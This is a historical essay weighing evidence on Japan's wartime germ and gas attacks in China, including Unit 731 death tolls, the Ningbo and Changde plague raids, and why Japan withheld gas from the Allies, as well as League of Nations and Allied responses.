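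He treats all 850 as victims of experiments, which may be slightly too many. A note links 66 of the plague cases to an epidemic in Changchun, and the unit's pathologists may simply have collected those bodies. (That epidemic may not have been natural either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, report that Tsuneishi's later work identifies a plague operation at Nong'an, near Changchun.) The list is also incomplete. It stops two years before the end of the war, leaves out the bomb tests at Anda, and includes only people whose organs were preserved. About 850 is therefore a reasonable minimum for the deaths up to mid-1943. The figure of 3,000 for the whole war is plausible but rough.

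Ji's figure for prisoners who died in the Japanese army's gas tests is also about 3,000. Unit 731 tested gas on prisoners too, so adding the two totals could count some people twice.

The Japanese government long said it had no records detailing what Unit 731 did. In March 2025 Yamazoe Taku, a Communist member of parliament, produced some from the defence ministry's archive. Japan Press Weekly's *Claim of ‘No data’ on wartime Unit 731’s human experimentation* (2025) describes papers on the effects of lethal gas on human subjects, including nerve damage, skin damage and vomiting. An army surgeon who had belonged to Unit 731 donated them in 1964. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru replied that the government had no way to confirm they were authentic. The papers are consistent with the specimen list, which includes 16 deaths from mustard gas.

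### Ningbo and Quzhou, 1940

After a small germ warfare trial against Soviet troops in 1939, the army began targeting Chinese cities. In July 1940 it sent secret freight south by rail, and the railway command ordered its staff to leave the contents off the waybill. Unit 731 supplied the germs, and Unit 1644 in Nanjing served as the forward base.

At seven in the morning on 27 October 1940, Japanese bombers flew low over the centre of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai with about 300,000 people. They dropped plague-infected fleas, along with grain and cotton. Nobody collected any of it. The first victim died on 30 October, and by 2 November it was clear that the city had an epidemic. The authorities sealed off the affected area that day, before they knew what the disease was. Doctors identified it as plague the next day, by which time 37 people had died.

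The city had no effective drugs against plague and relied on ordinary public health measures. An epidemic prevention bureau enforced the quarantine, the local newspaper kept residents informed, and the authorities eventually burned down the infected buildings. Residents largely cooperated. The last two victims died on 2 December, five weeks after the raid.

There are three counts of the dead. Two Ningbo researchers published a list of 106 victims by name in 1994, which Tsuneishi considers very valuable. Wilson et al. (2016), in *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology*, found 78 cases and 74 deaths, including seven entire families. A later version of this reconstruction raised the count to 165 cases and 112 deaths. The 2016 figures were probably incomplete, since 95 per cent of the known patients had died, compared with 68 per cent in the later version,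 and survivors tend to leave fewer records than the dead. The list of names and the later count differ by only six deaths, which is close for an outbreak that researchers reconstructed after half a century.

On the later count, the attack killed about one resident in 2,700. Tsuneishi judges it a military failure, given the risk to the bombers. Ishii seems to have been disappointed too. In February 1941 he told the Kwantung Army's medical chief that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". Inside the unit, though, officers presented the raid as a success. Nishi testified that he had seen a secret film of the operation, which ended with Ishii climbing out of an aircraft, followed by a shot of a Chinese newspaper reporting plague in Ningbo. The unit had no observers in the city to show on film, so it used the newspaper as proof that the attack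 had worked.

Wilson and his co-authors were cautious about whether the Japanese army caused this outbreak. The men who testified at Khabarovsk had supported the operation but had not carried it out, and as prisoners they may have spoken under pressure. American missionaries in Ningbo described the epidemic but not the act of spreading it. The better evidence comes from the Japanese side. Yang and Wang describe how Japanese historians used the journal of Imoto Kumao, an army staff officer, and the papers of Kaneko Junichi, one of the unit's doctors, to establish when, where and how the army attacked. Both men were writing during the war for their own side, so Soviet pressure cannot explain what they wrote.

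The same documents place a plague operation at Quzhou, an inland city also in Zhejiang. In August 2002 the Tokyo District Court accepted that the attacks on Quzhou, Ningbo and Changde had happened. The Christian Science Monitor's *Belatedly, Japan admits use of germ warfare* quotes the presiding judge, Iwata Koji, as finding that Japanese troops used germ weapons "on the orders of the Imperial Army's headquarters", and that many residents died. The court nevertheless dismissed the claims of all 180 Chinese plaintiffs, who had each asked for ten million yen and a published apology (Tokyo District Court, 2002). A Japanese court had no obvious motive to exaggerate what the Japanese army did, so its findings of fact carry some weight. Iwata's legal finding that the army had violated the Geneva and Hague conventions is more debatable. Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol at the time, so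 the Geneva part of the finding holds only if the ban was already customary law.

### Jinhua and Changde

An epidemic started deliberately could pass for a natural one, whereas soldiers under a gas attack knew they had been attacked. Tsuneishi argues that one tactic open to attackers was to create confusion about whether a weapon had been used.

On 28 November 1940, only a month after Ningbo, three aircraft flew over Jinhua, another city in Zhejiang, and dropped large numbers of small granules. This time people gathered them up, and a local hospital examined them and reported bacteria that looked like plague. No outbreak followed, perhaps because the townspeople had been warned to stay indoors. Chinese doctors now had physical evidence as well as a suspicious epidemic, though foreign governments may not have believed them.

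In the autumn of 1941, the unit again dropped plague-carrying fleas from aircraft, this time on Changde, a city much deeper in the interior. The Khabarovsk indictment, the Tokyo judgment and the Japanese wartime papers all include this attack, so there is little doubt that it happened.

Its results are much less clear. Tsuneishi writes that the Chinese applied what they had learned the year before and kept casualties in single digits, and he concludes that dropping infected fleas on cities was quite ineffective. But a Chinese survey of victims put the toll in and around Changde at 7,643 deaths. The low figure must refer to the first cluster of cases after the raid, and the high one can only be right if plague then spread through the surrounding countryside.

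If the attack did kill 7,643 people, about seventy times as many as the raid on Ningbo, Tsuneishi is wrong to call it a failure. But it is hard to show from a survey made long afterwards that everyone counted died of plague, or that the plague came from the aircraft.

### The campaign of 1942

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese army launched an offensive through Zhejiang and into neighbouring Jiangxi. Ishii's units took part, on a larger scale than before, but accounts of what they did differ. Tsuneishi describes aircraft dropping germs, mainly cholera, on the battlefield. At Khabarovsk, Kawashima and his former subordinate Karasawa Tomio said that from July onwards, as Japanese troops withdrew, parties from the unit contaminated the ground the troops were leaving so that the advancing Chinese would fall ill. Karasawa said that he had overseen the preparation of paratyphoid and anthrax for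 this. Both things could have happened, at different stages of the campaign. Japanese documents also indicate plague operations at Guangxin, Guangfeng and Yushan in Jiangxi.

The campaign's best-known result is the harm it did to Japan's own soldiers. Tsuneishi reports more than 10,000 casualties and over 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera, and says all the victims were Japanese.

These figures come from one Japanese medic, whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He told his interrogators that Japanese troops had overrun an area already hit by a germ attack and suffered more than 10,000 casualties within a very short time. He had seen statistics at the Nanjing water purification headquarters, the cover name for Unit 1644, that showed over 1,700 dead. He believed the real number was higher because officers commonly lowered unpleasant figures.

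The medic had no obvious reason to invent this, and he named a specific office where he had seen the death figures. But he was recalling them about two years later, and he seems to have given no written source for the 10,000. It is also uncertain whether the germ attack caused the deaths. Cholera was a familiar danger for armies in China in summer, and Karasawa did not list it among the agents he had prepared for the 1942 expedition. That doesn't rule out the attack as the cause, since Unit 1644 could grow its own bacteria. The safest reading is that a serious epidemic struck Japanese troops during the campaign and that at least one medic in a position to hear about it blamed the army's own weapon, but the exact numbers are unconfirmed.

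Tsuneishi's claim that all the victims were Japanese goes further than this evidence allows. The medic saw Japanese army statistics, which are unlikely to have included Chinese villagers. Chinese civilians lived in the same contaminated area and had far less medical care, so it would be surprising if none fell ill.

According to Tsuneishi, the army's general staff lost all confidence in germ weapons after the campaign. Ishii's unit turned to developing a bomb that would spread germs without exposing Japanese troops to them, and was still breeding fleas for the bomb in early 1945.

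### Hundreds of deaths, or hundreds of thousands?

Estimates of how many people Japan's germ weapons killed differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Chinese plaintiffs file appeal in WWII germ warfare case* reported that the plaintiffs in the Tokyo case claimed at least 2,100 deaths. It also cites historians' estimate that Unit 731 may have killed as many as 250,000 people "in experiments". That cannot be right as worded, because the usual estimate for the experiments is 3,000. The reporter presumably combined deaths from the experiments and the attacks.

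| Figure | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 106 deaths | Ningbo, victims listed by name | Ningbo researchers, cited by Tsuneishi |
| At least 2,100 deaths | Outbreaks in the Tokyo case | The plaintiffs, in Lawrence Journal-World |
| 7,643 deaths | Changde and the surrounding area | A Chinese survey of victims |
| Tens to hundreds of thousands of "deaths and casualties" | All attacks, in China and allegedly elsewhere in Asia | Grunden and Tuovinen |
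| Up to 300,000 deaths | All attacks | Unnamed historians, in The Christian Science Monitor |
| More than 300,000 deaths | All attacks in China | Xinhua |

The gap arises partly because some figures include only deaths in the first outbreak after a raid, while others include deaths in later epidemics that a raid may have started. Chen Zhifa, one of the plaintiffs, saw his father and elder brother die of plague at their home in Yiwu, in Zhejiang. Yiwu was not among the three targets the judge named. Whether their deaths belong in the total depends on whether the plague reached their home from a place the Japanese had attacked, and for most families nobody recorded enough at the time to tell.

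Plague and cholera also occurred naturally in wartime China, and more people caught them as fighting drove refugees across the country. Yang and Wang acknowledge that some Chinese researchers used ordinary epidemic prevention records as evidence of germ warfare, and so counted victims of natural epidemics as victims of the Japanese army. This admission is significant because Yang is a researcher at the Harbin museum that released the Hailar files and has no evident reason to understate Japan's crimes.

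Japanese records might have settled some of this, but the army destroyed most of them. It burned documents and blew up or set fire to buildings as the Soviet army approached. Tanizaki Hitoshi, a former medic at Hailar, recalled that his branch set fire to all its facilities before it retreated. The lost records might have shown a much larger toll, but their loss isn't evidence for any particular number.

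The source of each figure also matters. The plaintiffs had to defend theirs in a Japanese court, which gave them a reason to be careful. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was writing for the anniversary of Japan's surrender. In 2002 The Christian Science Monitor gave 300,000 as the highest number historians thought possible, but by 2026 Xinhua was giving it as a minimum. Neither shows how anyone arrived at that number, and the Hailar files, which Xinhua reported on in the same article, have no bearing on it.

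Researchers can document several hundred deaths from the attacks fairly well, mostly by counting the dead in particular outbreaks. With later epidemics included, the attacks probably killed thousands of people and possibly tens of thousands, particularly if the 1942 campaign spread cholera among civilians as well as soldiers. The claimed toll of 300,000 would require more than 2,600 outbreaks as deadly as the one in Ningbo.

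## Why did Japan not use these weapons against the United States?

In November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, Brigadier General Sherman Miles of American military intelligence reviewed reports of gas use in China and predicted, in a memorandum that Wakabayashi reproduces, that the Japanese would "undoubtedly use gas whenever and wherever it seems necessary or profitable". He was right about China, but Japanese troops used gas against American forces only a few times in almost four years of war, even when they were losing badly on islands they could not leave.

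### Orders, a recall and a few breaches

The army began to treat its enemies differently before it was at war with the West. The historian Herbert Bix describes two decisions in his biography of the emperor, quoted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan’s Biochemical Warfare*. In July 1940 the emperor approved a request to let the army's commander in southern China use poison gas. In July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, forbade them to use gas there. Bix presumes that the high command did not want to gas Western nations that could retaliate in kind. That is plausible, but the French authorities had agreed to let the troops in, so there was little fighting and little reason to use gas.

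When Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas against them, according to the 1946 inquiry by the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ AFPAC. Walter Grunden, in his chapter in Friedrich and colleagues, writes that the policy for the Pacific was to use gas only in defense, and only if the Allies used it first. In 1942 the Narashino school stopped training officers to attack with gas, and the army disbanded most of its offensive gas units or gave them other work. School officials said this was because the emperor feared that troops would use gas without authority.

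The order left gas munitions with the troops until the summer of 1944, when the army recalled them all to depots in the rear. Japan's leaders feared that Germany would turn to gas in desperation and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan too. They also worried that an isolated Japanese unit in a desperate position might use gas and provoke full-scale retaliation. The 1946 inquiry found that the Japanese were prepared to overlook small, local uses of gas by the Allies and would have tried to retaliate only against large attacks.

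Gas production ended at about the same time. By mid-1944 Japan had decided not to start a gas war, and the army and navy converted their gas plants to other purposes. Okunoshima switched to conventional explosives that September.

The known breaches were small. On 23 and 28 January 1943, Japanese soldiers on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, used toxic smoke against American troops. Grunden thinks a few desperate men probably did this without any plan from above, and the timing supports him, because Japan was about to evacuate the island. The United States did not respond with gas, so it evidently did not treat every breach as the start of a gas war.

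Evidence of gas attacks on British forces in Malaya or Burma is harder to find, and Grunden mentions none. Reports of germ weapons in Burma are weak. 2LT National News quotes an American warning from early 1944 that the Japanese were dropping "Christmas ball" containers along the border between Burma and China. It also cites an American record that the Japanese had ordered Burmese people to supply live rats and mice, which the army speculated might be for spreading plague. Neither report shows that anyone fell ill, and the target on that border could as easily have been Chinese troops as British ones.

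Prisoners may be another exception. Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* describes a 1988 article in which Yuki Tanaka alleged that Japan had tested poison on prisoners of war, including Americans. If he is right, Japan could harm those Americans in secret, much as it could the Chinese prisoners at Pingfang, and the United States could not retaliate for something it did not know about.

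### Tojo's three reasons

Lieutenant Colonel Beebe, who questioned the generals about gas in China, also asked why they had not used it against the Americans. Tojo answered that gas was against international law, which Japan had to follow, that American industry could produce far more gas than Japan's, and that retaliation from the air would have been disastrous because Japan was a crowded island country.

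Tojo said that the Army General Staff had wanted to use gas as American forces closed in, especially in the Marianas, the island group that includes Saipan. He said he had expressly forbidden it and that Sugiyama, who succeeded him as war minister in July 1944, had supported him. His account is slightly odd, because he was also chief of the Army General Staff from February to July 1944. American forces landed on Saipan in June, so for much of the campaign he would have been overruling his own subordinates. Still, the account suggests that the policy depended on a few men at the top. Some of the officers who would have planned the attacks were apparently willing to take the risk.

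Beebe questioned Tojo on 2 April 1946, a few weeks before the Tokyo trial began. Tojo's first reason, that he was obeying the law, deserves little weight, because he was about to be tried for war crimes and admitted in the same interview that he had approved the use of irritant gas in China. His other two reasons are more credible because they did less for his defence. Refraining from gas only because the enemy has more of it shows little respect for the law.

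But Beebe and his colleagues belonged to the Chemical Warfare Service, which had a professional interest in hearing that American gas had deterred Japan. A prisoner could easily have guessed that this answer would please them. Tojo told Beebe that President Roosevelt's public threat to retaliate had strengthened a view he already held. Major General Akiyama Kinsei, a former head of the Narashino school, went further and agreed that the threat had probably prevented gas warfare in the Pacific.

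Some of the evidence does not depend on what anyone later said about his motives. The 1946 inquiry lists the gas masks given to civilians in Japan's main cities: 1.65 million in 1941, 5.86 million in 1942, and 2.15 million over the rest of the war. Somebody in government was therefore worried about gas attacks on Japanese cities from the first year of the war with the United States. But the preparations were poor. The country had only four public gas shelters, and the authorities held no courses for ordinary civilians.

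The officers' testimony about the emperor's role should probably be discounted. Most of those questioned said that Japan could not have used gas against the Western powers without his personal decision, because of the danger of retaliation. The inquiry thought that the army had probably not asked him before using it in China. This contrast would be good evidence that the army considered gas against the West a much more serious matter, but the officers had reason to protect the emperor, and Bix's account of the July 1940 approval contradicts them about China.

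### Which explanation also fits China?

A good explanation of why the Japanese army did not use gas in the Pacific should also account for why it used gas in China during the same years. Grunden reports that Japanese gas attacks in China, including those with mustard and lewisite, increased in 1942 and 1943.

Treaty law does not explain why Japan used these weapons against China but not against the United States. Japan never had stronger treaty obligations to the United States than to China, and until December 1941 it had weaker ones, because the United States had not joined the 1899 gas declaration. The generals also claimed that special smoke was lawful. If they believed this, they had no legal reason to withhold the smoke from their troops on Guadalcanal or Saipan.

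The strongest argument that law played a part is that Japanese leaders cared about foreign opinion. That concern led the army ministry to ban lethal gas in China in 1937, but it did not restrain the army for long.

Battlefield conditions are a more plausible explanation. Grunden notes that the Japanese tended to use gas when attacking in open country, as in China, and that it was impractical when they were defending small islands at close quarters. This probably explains some of the restraint from 1943 onwards, but not the restraint in the first months of the war, when Japanese troops were attacking across South-East Asia. On the Bataan peninsula in the Philippines, American and Filipino troops held out in prepared positions until April 1942. The Japanese army had used special smoke to take similar positions in China, but Grunden reports no gas attack on Bataan.

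Yichang is also a problem for this explanation, because the garrison there was on the defensive and used gas to save itself. The General Staff's wish to use gas in the Marianas is another problem, because the officers who wanted it presumably thought it would help there.

Still, the terrain may have mattered by making retaliation more frightening. After the costly American landing at Tarawa in November 1943, General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, argued for gassing the remaining Japanese island garrisons. He considered the advantages of gas against dug-in defenders undeniable. If he was right, a gas war on the islands would have favoured the Americans, and Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers would have been among the first to suffer from it. In that case, the terrain is not really a separate explanation from the fear of retaliation.

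Shortages best explain why Japan did not use gas at the end of the war. In 1945 the Japanese considered defending the beaches of the home islands with gas, but rejected the idea because they had too little for extensive operations and needed their few remaining aircraft for suicide attacks on the invasion fleet. Stocks were low partly because the government had stopped production the year before, after deciding not to start a gas war, though Japan's urgent need for conventional explosives would have been a good reason to convert the Okunoshima gas plant anyway. Shortages are a weaker explanation for the earlier years. At its peak the plant made some 200 tons of mustard gas a month, and the army had enough gas shells to use them at Yichang in October 1941, so it could have spared some for the Philippines two months later.

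That leaves fear of retaliation, which Grunden considers the main cause. It most simply explains why Japan treated China differently, since China had no gas to retaliate with. It also explains why concern about what Germany might do led the army to recall its munitions in 1944, which would make little sense if gas were simply useless on islands. Finally, it explains why the army was willing to ignore small Allied gas attacks. An army that refrained only because of the law would have felt free to respond.

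The Chinese lacked masks as well as gas, so the army may have kept gas for China because it worked there and would have been much less effective against troops with good protection. The army had raised that doubt in its own 1939 booklet on gas, and it must have been part of the calculation. But the prospect of poor results would only have given commanders a reason not to bother with gas. It doesn't explain why the army had to forbid its use, or why it later collected the munitions from its own troops. Those measures suggest that the high command expected some troops to use gas if they could.

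Historians disagree about what the Japanese feared. Bix writes of a well-grounded fear of American gas, including forward-deployed stocks. Grunden, citing the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, says the United States was unprepared for gas warfare in the Pacific throughout the war. In 1942 it did not have enough gas there to retaliate on a large scale. Both could be partly right. Tojo spoke of American productive capacity and did not mention any particular stockpile, so even gas that American factories had not yet made could have deterred Japan, as long as its leaders believed it would come.

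They were right about American capacity. openDemocracy describes an American plan to attack Japanese cities with gas before an invasion, starting with Tokyo. Bombers would have dropped more than 56,000 tons of gas bombs in the first fifteen days and almost 24,000 tons a month after that. Even if the casings made up half the weight, the first fifteen days would have used about four times as much gas as Okunoshima ever produced.

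The Japanese also expected Britain to be able to use gas. *Japanese Toxic Smoke Candles*, published in the American bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends* in September 1942, noted that a Japanese manual for the south-west Pacific mentioned this possibility.

Japan's plan for winning the war may have given its leaders another reason for caution. In a lecture on the balloon bombs and preparations for fighting on the home islands, Yamada Akira (2024) outlines the strategy of November 1941, which was to shock the Americans with surprise attacks, seize the resources of South-East Asia, and hold out until Britain collapsed and the American public lost the will to go on. Gassing American soldiers would have made a negotiated end much less likely. Yamada does not draw this conclusion about gas, and this motive is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, since both concern how the Americans would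 have responded.

### Plans for germ attacks on Americans

Germ weapons differ from gas because the army largely stopped using them in China too. Bix dates their last use there to 1942, and Tsuneishi says the general staff lost faith in them after that year's campaign in Zhejiang. The lack of germ attacks on Americans after 1942 therefore needs no special explanation. The army's treatment of the two enemies can be compared fairly only over a few months in 1942, when it was both spreading disease in China and fighting the United States. This makes the germ weapons record much weaker evidence of American deterrence than the gas record.

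Japan reportedly had several plans to use germs against Americans, but the sources are poor. The fullest summary is *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night* (Cox, 2021). Samuel Cox, who was director of the US Navy's history office, relied mainly on popular books. He is precise about submarines but less careful about germ warfare. For example, he suggests that Japanese germ weapons may have killed more than 500,000 Chinese, well above even Xinhua's figure. Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center interviewed Mizobuchi, a Unit 731 training officer who was then 76, and reported his claims in a newspaper opinion piece, *Tokyo Must Address the Actions of Its Wartime ‘Killing Machine’*. The best institutional source is Meiji University's museum (2024) on the Noborito research institute, the army laboratory that developed Japan's balloon bombs.

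| Reported plan | Who reports it | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Plague bombs on Bataan, 1942 | Cox | The defenders surrendered first |
| Germ attack on Saipan, June 1944 | Mizobuchi, in Cooper | Aborted, for reasons Cooper does not give |
| Germs carried to Iwo Jima by glider, 1945 | Unnamed reports, in Cox | The gliders never reached Unit 731 to be loaded |
| Germs carried to America by balloon, 1944–45 | The Noborito museum | The army loaded ordinary bombs |
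| Plague on San Diego, 1945 | Mizobuchi, in Cooper; Cox | A veto, a lack of submarines, then surrender |

The evidence is strongest for the balloon plan. Between November 1944 and April 1945, the army released about 9,300 balloons to drift across the Pacific. About 300 are known to have arrived, and they killed six people in a single incident. The 1946 inquiry found no evidence linking the balloons to germ warfare but could not rule it out. According to the museum, the army apparently first considered loading them with germs that attack people, then prepared to load a cattle plague virus to damage American food production. In the end it used explosive and incendiary bombs. Fear of retaliation would explain the change, but so would doubts about whether the virus would survive the journey.

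The San Diego plan, called Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night, is more famous but less certain. Eno Yoshio, a former naval officer who said he had helped to plan it, first described it publicly in a newspaper interview in 1977. He was reluctant to talk about it because it involved the laws of war, which makes him a better witness than most, though he was speaking more than thirty years later. According to Cox, five large submarines were to carry small aircraft across the Pacific, and pilots would crash the aircraft, loaded with plague-infected fleas, into West Coast cities. Planners finished the plan in late March 1945, but Umezu Yoshijiro, the army chief of staff, then vetoed it.

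Accounts differ on why Umezu refused. Cox says that he did so partly because the navy did not have five such submarines. Popular histories quote him as saying that germ warfare would turn a war between two countries into an endless struggle between humanity and bacteria, and that the world would scorn Japan. The words may be genuine, but they are hard to reconcile with the order he issued in July 1940, as commander of the Kwantung Army, that sent Unit 731's men south before the raid on Ningbo.

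Whether the plan ended with his veto is also uncertain. Cox says that Umezu took a new interest in it in August 1945, with the attack set for 22 September. Mizobuchi told Cooper that he had helped to train pilots for it in July. But Cox's own account of the submarines makes this hard to believe. Only two of the class entered service as aircraft carriers. By June they were rehearsing an attack on the Panama Canal, and the navy then assigned them to a suicide attack on American aircraft carriers at Ulithi, an atoll in the western Pacific. Some officers may well have kept the idea alive and even trained men for it, but Japan was never close to being able to carry out the plan as designed.

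By the spring of 1945, Japan probably also feared retaliation less. American bombers were already burning its cities, and Cox describes the plan to attack San Diego as revenge for those raids. Gas could still have made the bombing much worse, as the Japanese understood when they rejected using it to defend their beaches. But their government was harder to deter than in 1941 because it had already lost most of what an enemy could destroy. Japan's lack of submarines may have protected San Diego at least as much as the threat of retaliation did.

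### Nomonhan, 1939

The incident that fits least well with fear of retaliation happened in 1939, before the war with the United States, when Japanese and Soviet forces fought a large battle at Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia. According to Tsuneishi, towards the end of the fighting in August, Ishii's men put typhoid and other intestinal germs into the Holsten, a river from which the Soviet army drew its water.

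The Soviet Union was a strong enemy with a large army on the Manchurian border. Wakabayashi reports that it also deployed mustard gas in the Far East, though he does not say when. The Geneva Protocol left it free to retaliate against Japan. If the ability to retaliate were enough to protect a country, Soviet troops should have been safe from this attack.

The attack was secret, though, and a Soviet doctor who saw a few cases of typhoid would have had little reason to suspect the Japanese, because soldiers often caught it from bad water. If the Japanese had used gas, the Soviets would have known at once. Perhaps Ishii's superiors thought that the Soviet Union could not retaliate for an attack it did not notice. That would also explain why some Japanese officers reportedly considered using plague at Bataan while the army's ban on gas was in force, although the evidence that they did is thin.

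Tsuneishi thinks that few Soviet soldiers fell ill, and that Ishii's group knew the method was unlikely to work but went ahead mainly to try out a germ weapon in combat. If so, the risk may instead have seemed small because the attack was expected to do little harm, whether or not the Soviets found out. The only death he reports is that of a Japanese soldier who spilled contaminated liquid on himself at the river and died of typhoid in the army hospital at Hailar.

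Tsuneishi cites no document for the Nomonhan episode and does not say who approved it. If the order came from Tokyo, the high command was willing to attack a major power with germs when it expected to get away with it. If Ishii acted with only local approval, the episode is mainly evidence of how loosely the army controlled him. In 1942 the emperor reportedly worried that troops might use gas without authority, which suggests that control was a problem.

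## What did other governments do to protect China?

China had no gas to retaliate with, so it asked other governments to punish Japan. This is third-party enforcement, in which states punish a breach even though they were not its victims. The Geneva Protocol did not provide for it, but Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations provided for sanctions against a member that went to war illegally. Article 17 extended this to non-members such as Japan, which had quit the League in 1933 after other members called on it to withdraw from Manchuria.

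### Resolutions at Geneva

China first complained to the League about gas in October 1937. On 6 October the League's Assembly adopted a report that found the Japanese invasion illegal. According to the minutes in League of Nations (1938), the Assembly also assured China of its moral support and recommended that members consider how far each could help, which left every government free to decide that it could not.

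The first reports of gas were hard to check. According to General Miles's memorandum of November 1941, which Wakabayashi reproduces, an American assistant attaché visited a hospital in Nanjing in the autumn of 1937 to see three or four suspected mustard gas casualties. He took two doctors from American and British gunboats, but ten days had passed since the alleged attack. The British doctor said "it might have been scabies", but the Austrian head of the hospital and several Chinese doctors certified that it was mustard gas.

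On 10 May 1938 the Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, told the League's Council that members had done almost nothing for China since October. He warned that Japan might use gas to break through the Chinese lines in Shandong. The Council was also discussing Ethiopia, because Britain wanted members to be free to recognise Italy's conquest, according to a New Zealand report reproduced in Papers Past. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia two years earlier, and any Japanese diplomat following the session could see that the League's leading members were preparing to forgive Italy.

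The Council debated in secret for three hours on 13 May and agreed to warn Japan, as the Otago Daily Times' *Use of Poison Gas* (1938) reported. The warning it adopted the next day was very mild. In the paragraph on gas, which did not mention Japan, the Council recalled that the use of toxic gases was "a method of war condemned by international law" and asked governments to send in any information they obtained, according to the text in Papers Past. Poland abstained on the resolution as a whole but accepted the part about gas because it stated a general rule "without giving any judgment or opinion on specific facts". A Japanese spokesman denied that Japan had used gas or was considering it. That month, General Hata's troops used tear and sneezing gas in the Xuzhou campaign, close to the front that Koo had described.

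China then supplied the information the Council had asked for. In August its delegate submitted Dr Talbot's report on the nineteen gassed soldiers from Matang, according to the Northern Advocate's *Japanese Use Poison Gas* (1938). *The Consul at Geneva (Bucknell) to the Secretary of State* (1938) reports that China sent another note on 7 September about repeated gas attacks during the advance on Wuhan. On 16 September Koo asked the Assembly for an embargo on arms, oil, raw materials and credit for Japan. He also wanted the League to send neutral observers to the front, as Bucknell, the American consul, told Washington that evening.

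The Council first invited Japan to submit to the League's rules for settling disputes, and Japan refused on 22 September. Under Article 17, this refusal made sanctions possible. The Council acknowledged this in its report of 30 September but left each member to decide whether to impose any, because the conditions for joint action were "not yet assured". Bucknell had telegraphed the day before that members had "watered down" the text in a secret session.

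Koo did not get the neutral observers he had asked for either. In a separate resolution on gas, which Papers Past also reproduces, the Council invited governments with diplomats in China to investigate cases that came to their notice, "so far as this may prove practicable". Diplomats posted in the cities would often reach the casualties late, as the Americans had in Nanjing, whereas observers at the front might have seen fresh wounds and spent canisters.

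The Soviet delegate, Litvinov, told the Council that its report could neither deter aggressors nor stop them, and that sanctions would work only if members imposed them together. He said his government was ready to take part. The offer carried little risk, since he knew the others had already refused, but he was right about the report. The British delegate replied to Koo that his government had done its best within the limits of the situation. Britain was constrained mostly by events in Europe. On the same day, Britain and France signed the Munich agreement, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, and neither wanted a confrontation with Japan as well. The United States, Japan's main supplier of oil, was not in the League, so even an embargo by every member would have left Japan's main oil supply intact.

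The resolution had no visible effect on the fighting. The Wuhan campaign was under way, and Chinese officials said that gas attacks were becoming more frequent, according to a dispatch in Papers Past.

Doubts about the evidence do not explain the League's inaction very well. The American embassy accepted Talbot's diagnosis without question. In September 1938 a British intelligence officer in Hong Kong obtained a device, probably a smoke candle, that the Chinese had captured on the Yangtze. Analysts in Hong Kong found an arsenic-based irritant in it. So by the autumn of 1938 at least two outside governments had good reason to believe the Chinese.

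By May 1939 gas had almost dropped off the agenda. A Chinese delegate told Bucknell in confidence that Britain and France hoped to draw Japan away from Germany and Italy and seemed unwilling to offend it. The draft resolution Bucknell sent to Washington that month was a request for governments to report on the bombing of Chinese civilians, and it did not mention gas. China's own draft was similar, so its delegates may have decided that bombing was the stronger case. On 13 May, nine days before Koo spoke to the Council, Imperial General Headquarters had issued Directive 452, an order to use mustard gas or lewisite in China and study the results.

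### The plague reports

In 1942 China reported to its new allies that Japan had attacked four Chinese cities with plague and killed hundreds of people. British and American specialists in germ warfare dismissed the report as not credible. Japanese wartime papers later showed that the specialists were wrong.

Their doubts are understandable given the evidence the Chinese could show them. The best physical evidence was the granules from Jinhua, where no outbreak had followed. The Chinese also had no captured weapon or Japanese order to settle the question, though they had both for gas.

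SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the first volume of the Swedish peace institute's study of chemical and biological warfare, suggests another reason. When the war began, governments thought of germ weapons mainly as a tool for saboteurs, who might contaminate wells or infect livestock. In 1940 the British feared that an enemy had tampered with cattle vaccine because three herds had fallen ill with brucellosis. Dropping fleas on a city from bombers was not the kind of attack governments had in mind.

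The Allies could take germ warfare seriously on poor evidence when they felt threatened themselves. SIPRI finds that the United States expanded its germ weapons programme in 1944 largely because of reports, which turned out to be false, of German missiles with germ warheads. Scepticism about the Chinese account lasted well beyond the war, and in 1971 SIPRI still titled its appendix on the subject "Alleged Japanese biological warfare in China".

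Even if the specialists had believed the Chinese, their governments might have done very little. The American government believed that Japan was using gas in China, and its response is a fair guide to how they might have acted.

### Roosevelt's two warnings

Miles's memorandum went to the president, the secretary of war and the State Department three weeks before Pearl Harbor. Wakabayashi finds it remarkable how little concern its readers showed for the Chinese. The American government was already citing Japanese aggression to justify trade sanctions, and Japan's use of gas would have been an ideal grievance to add.

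The United States spoke out only after it had entered the war. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Roosevelt (1942) said he had authoritative reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. If Japan persisted, he would regard such action "as though taken against the United States" and order "retaliation in kind and in full measure". This was a very plain example of extended deterrence, a threat by one state to retaliate for an attack on another. Roosevelt named the offender and the victim, which the gas paragraph of the League Council's resolution of May 1938 had not done, and he said what he would do.

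A Chinese spokesman responded that the Japanese had already used gas 800 times, the Evening Post's *Critical Time Ahead* (1942) reported. In his warning, Roosevelt had set no deadline and had not explained how much more gas would count as persisting. Since Japan was using gas regularly, he would soon have to either carry out the threat or ignore further attacks. He had also threatened retaliation only for gas, and the following month, according to Japanese testimony at Khabarovsk, Ishii's men began contaminating ground in Zhejiang with germs.

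Koo, by then ambassador in London, tested the promise in July 1942 by submitting a long written appeal about Japanese gas to the Pacific War Council, where China sat with Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand. Wakabayashi reports that all five ignored it. His claim that the Allies remained silent about gas in China during the war is too strong, because Roosevelt had publicly condemned it a month before Koo's appeal. But the appeal's reception is hard to reconcile with a policy of treating an attack on China as an attack on the United States.

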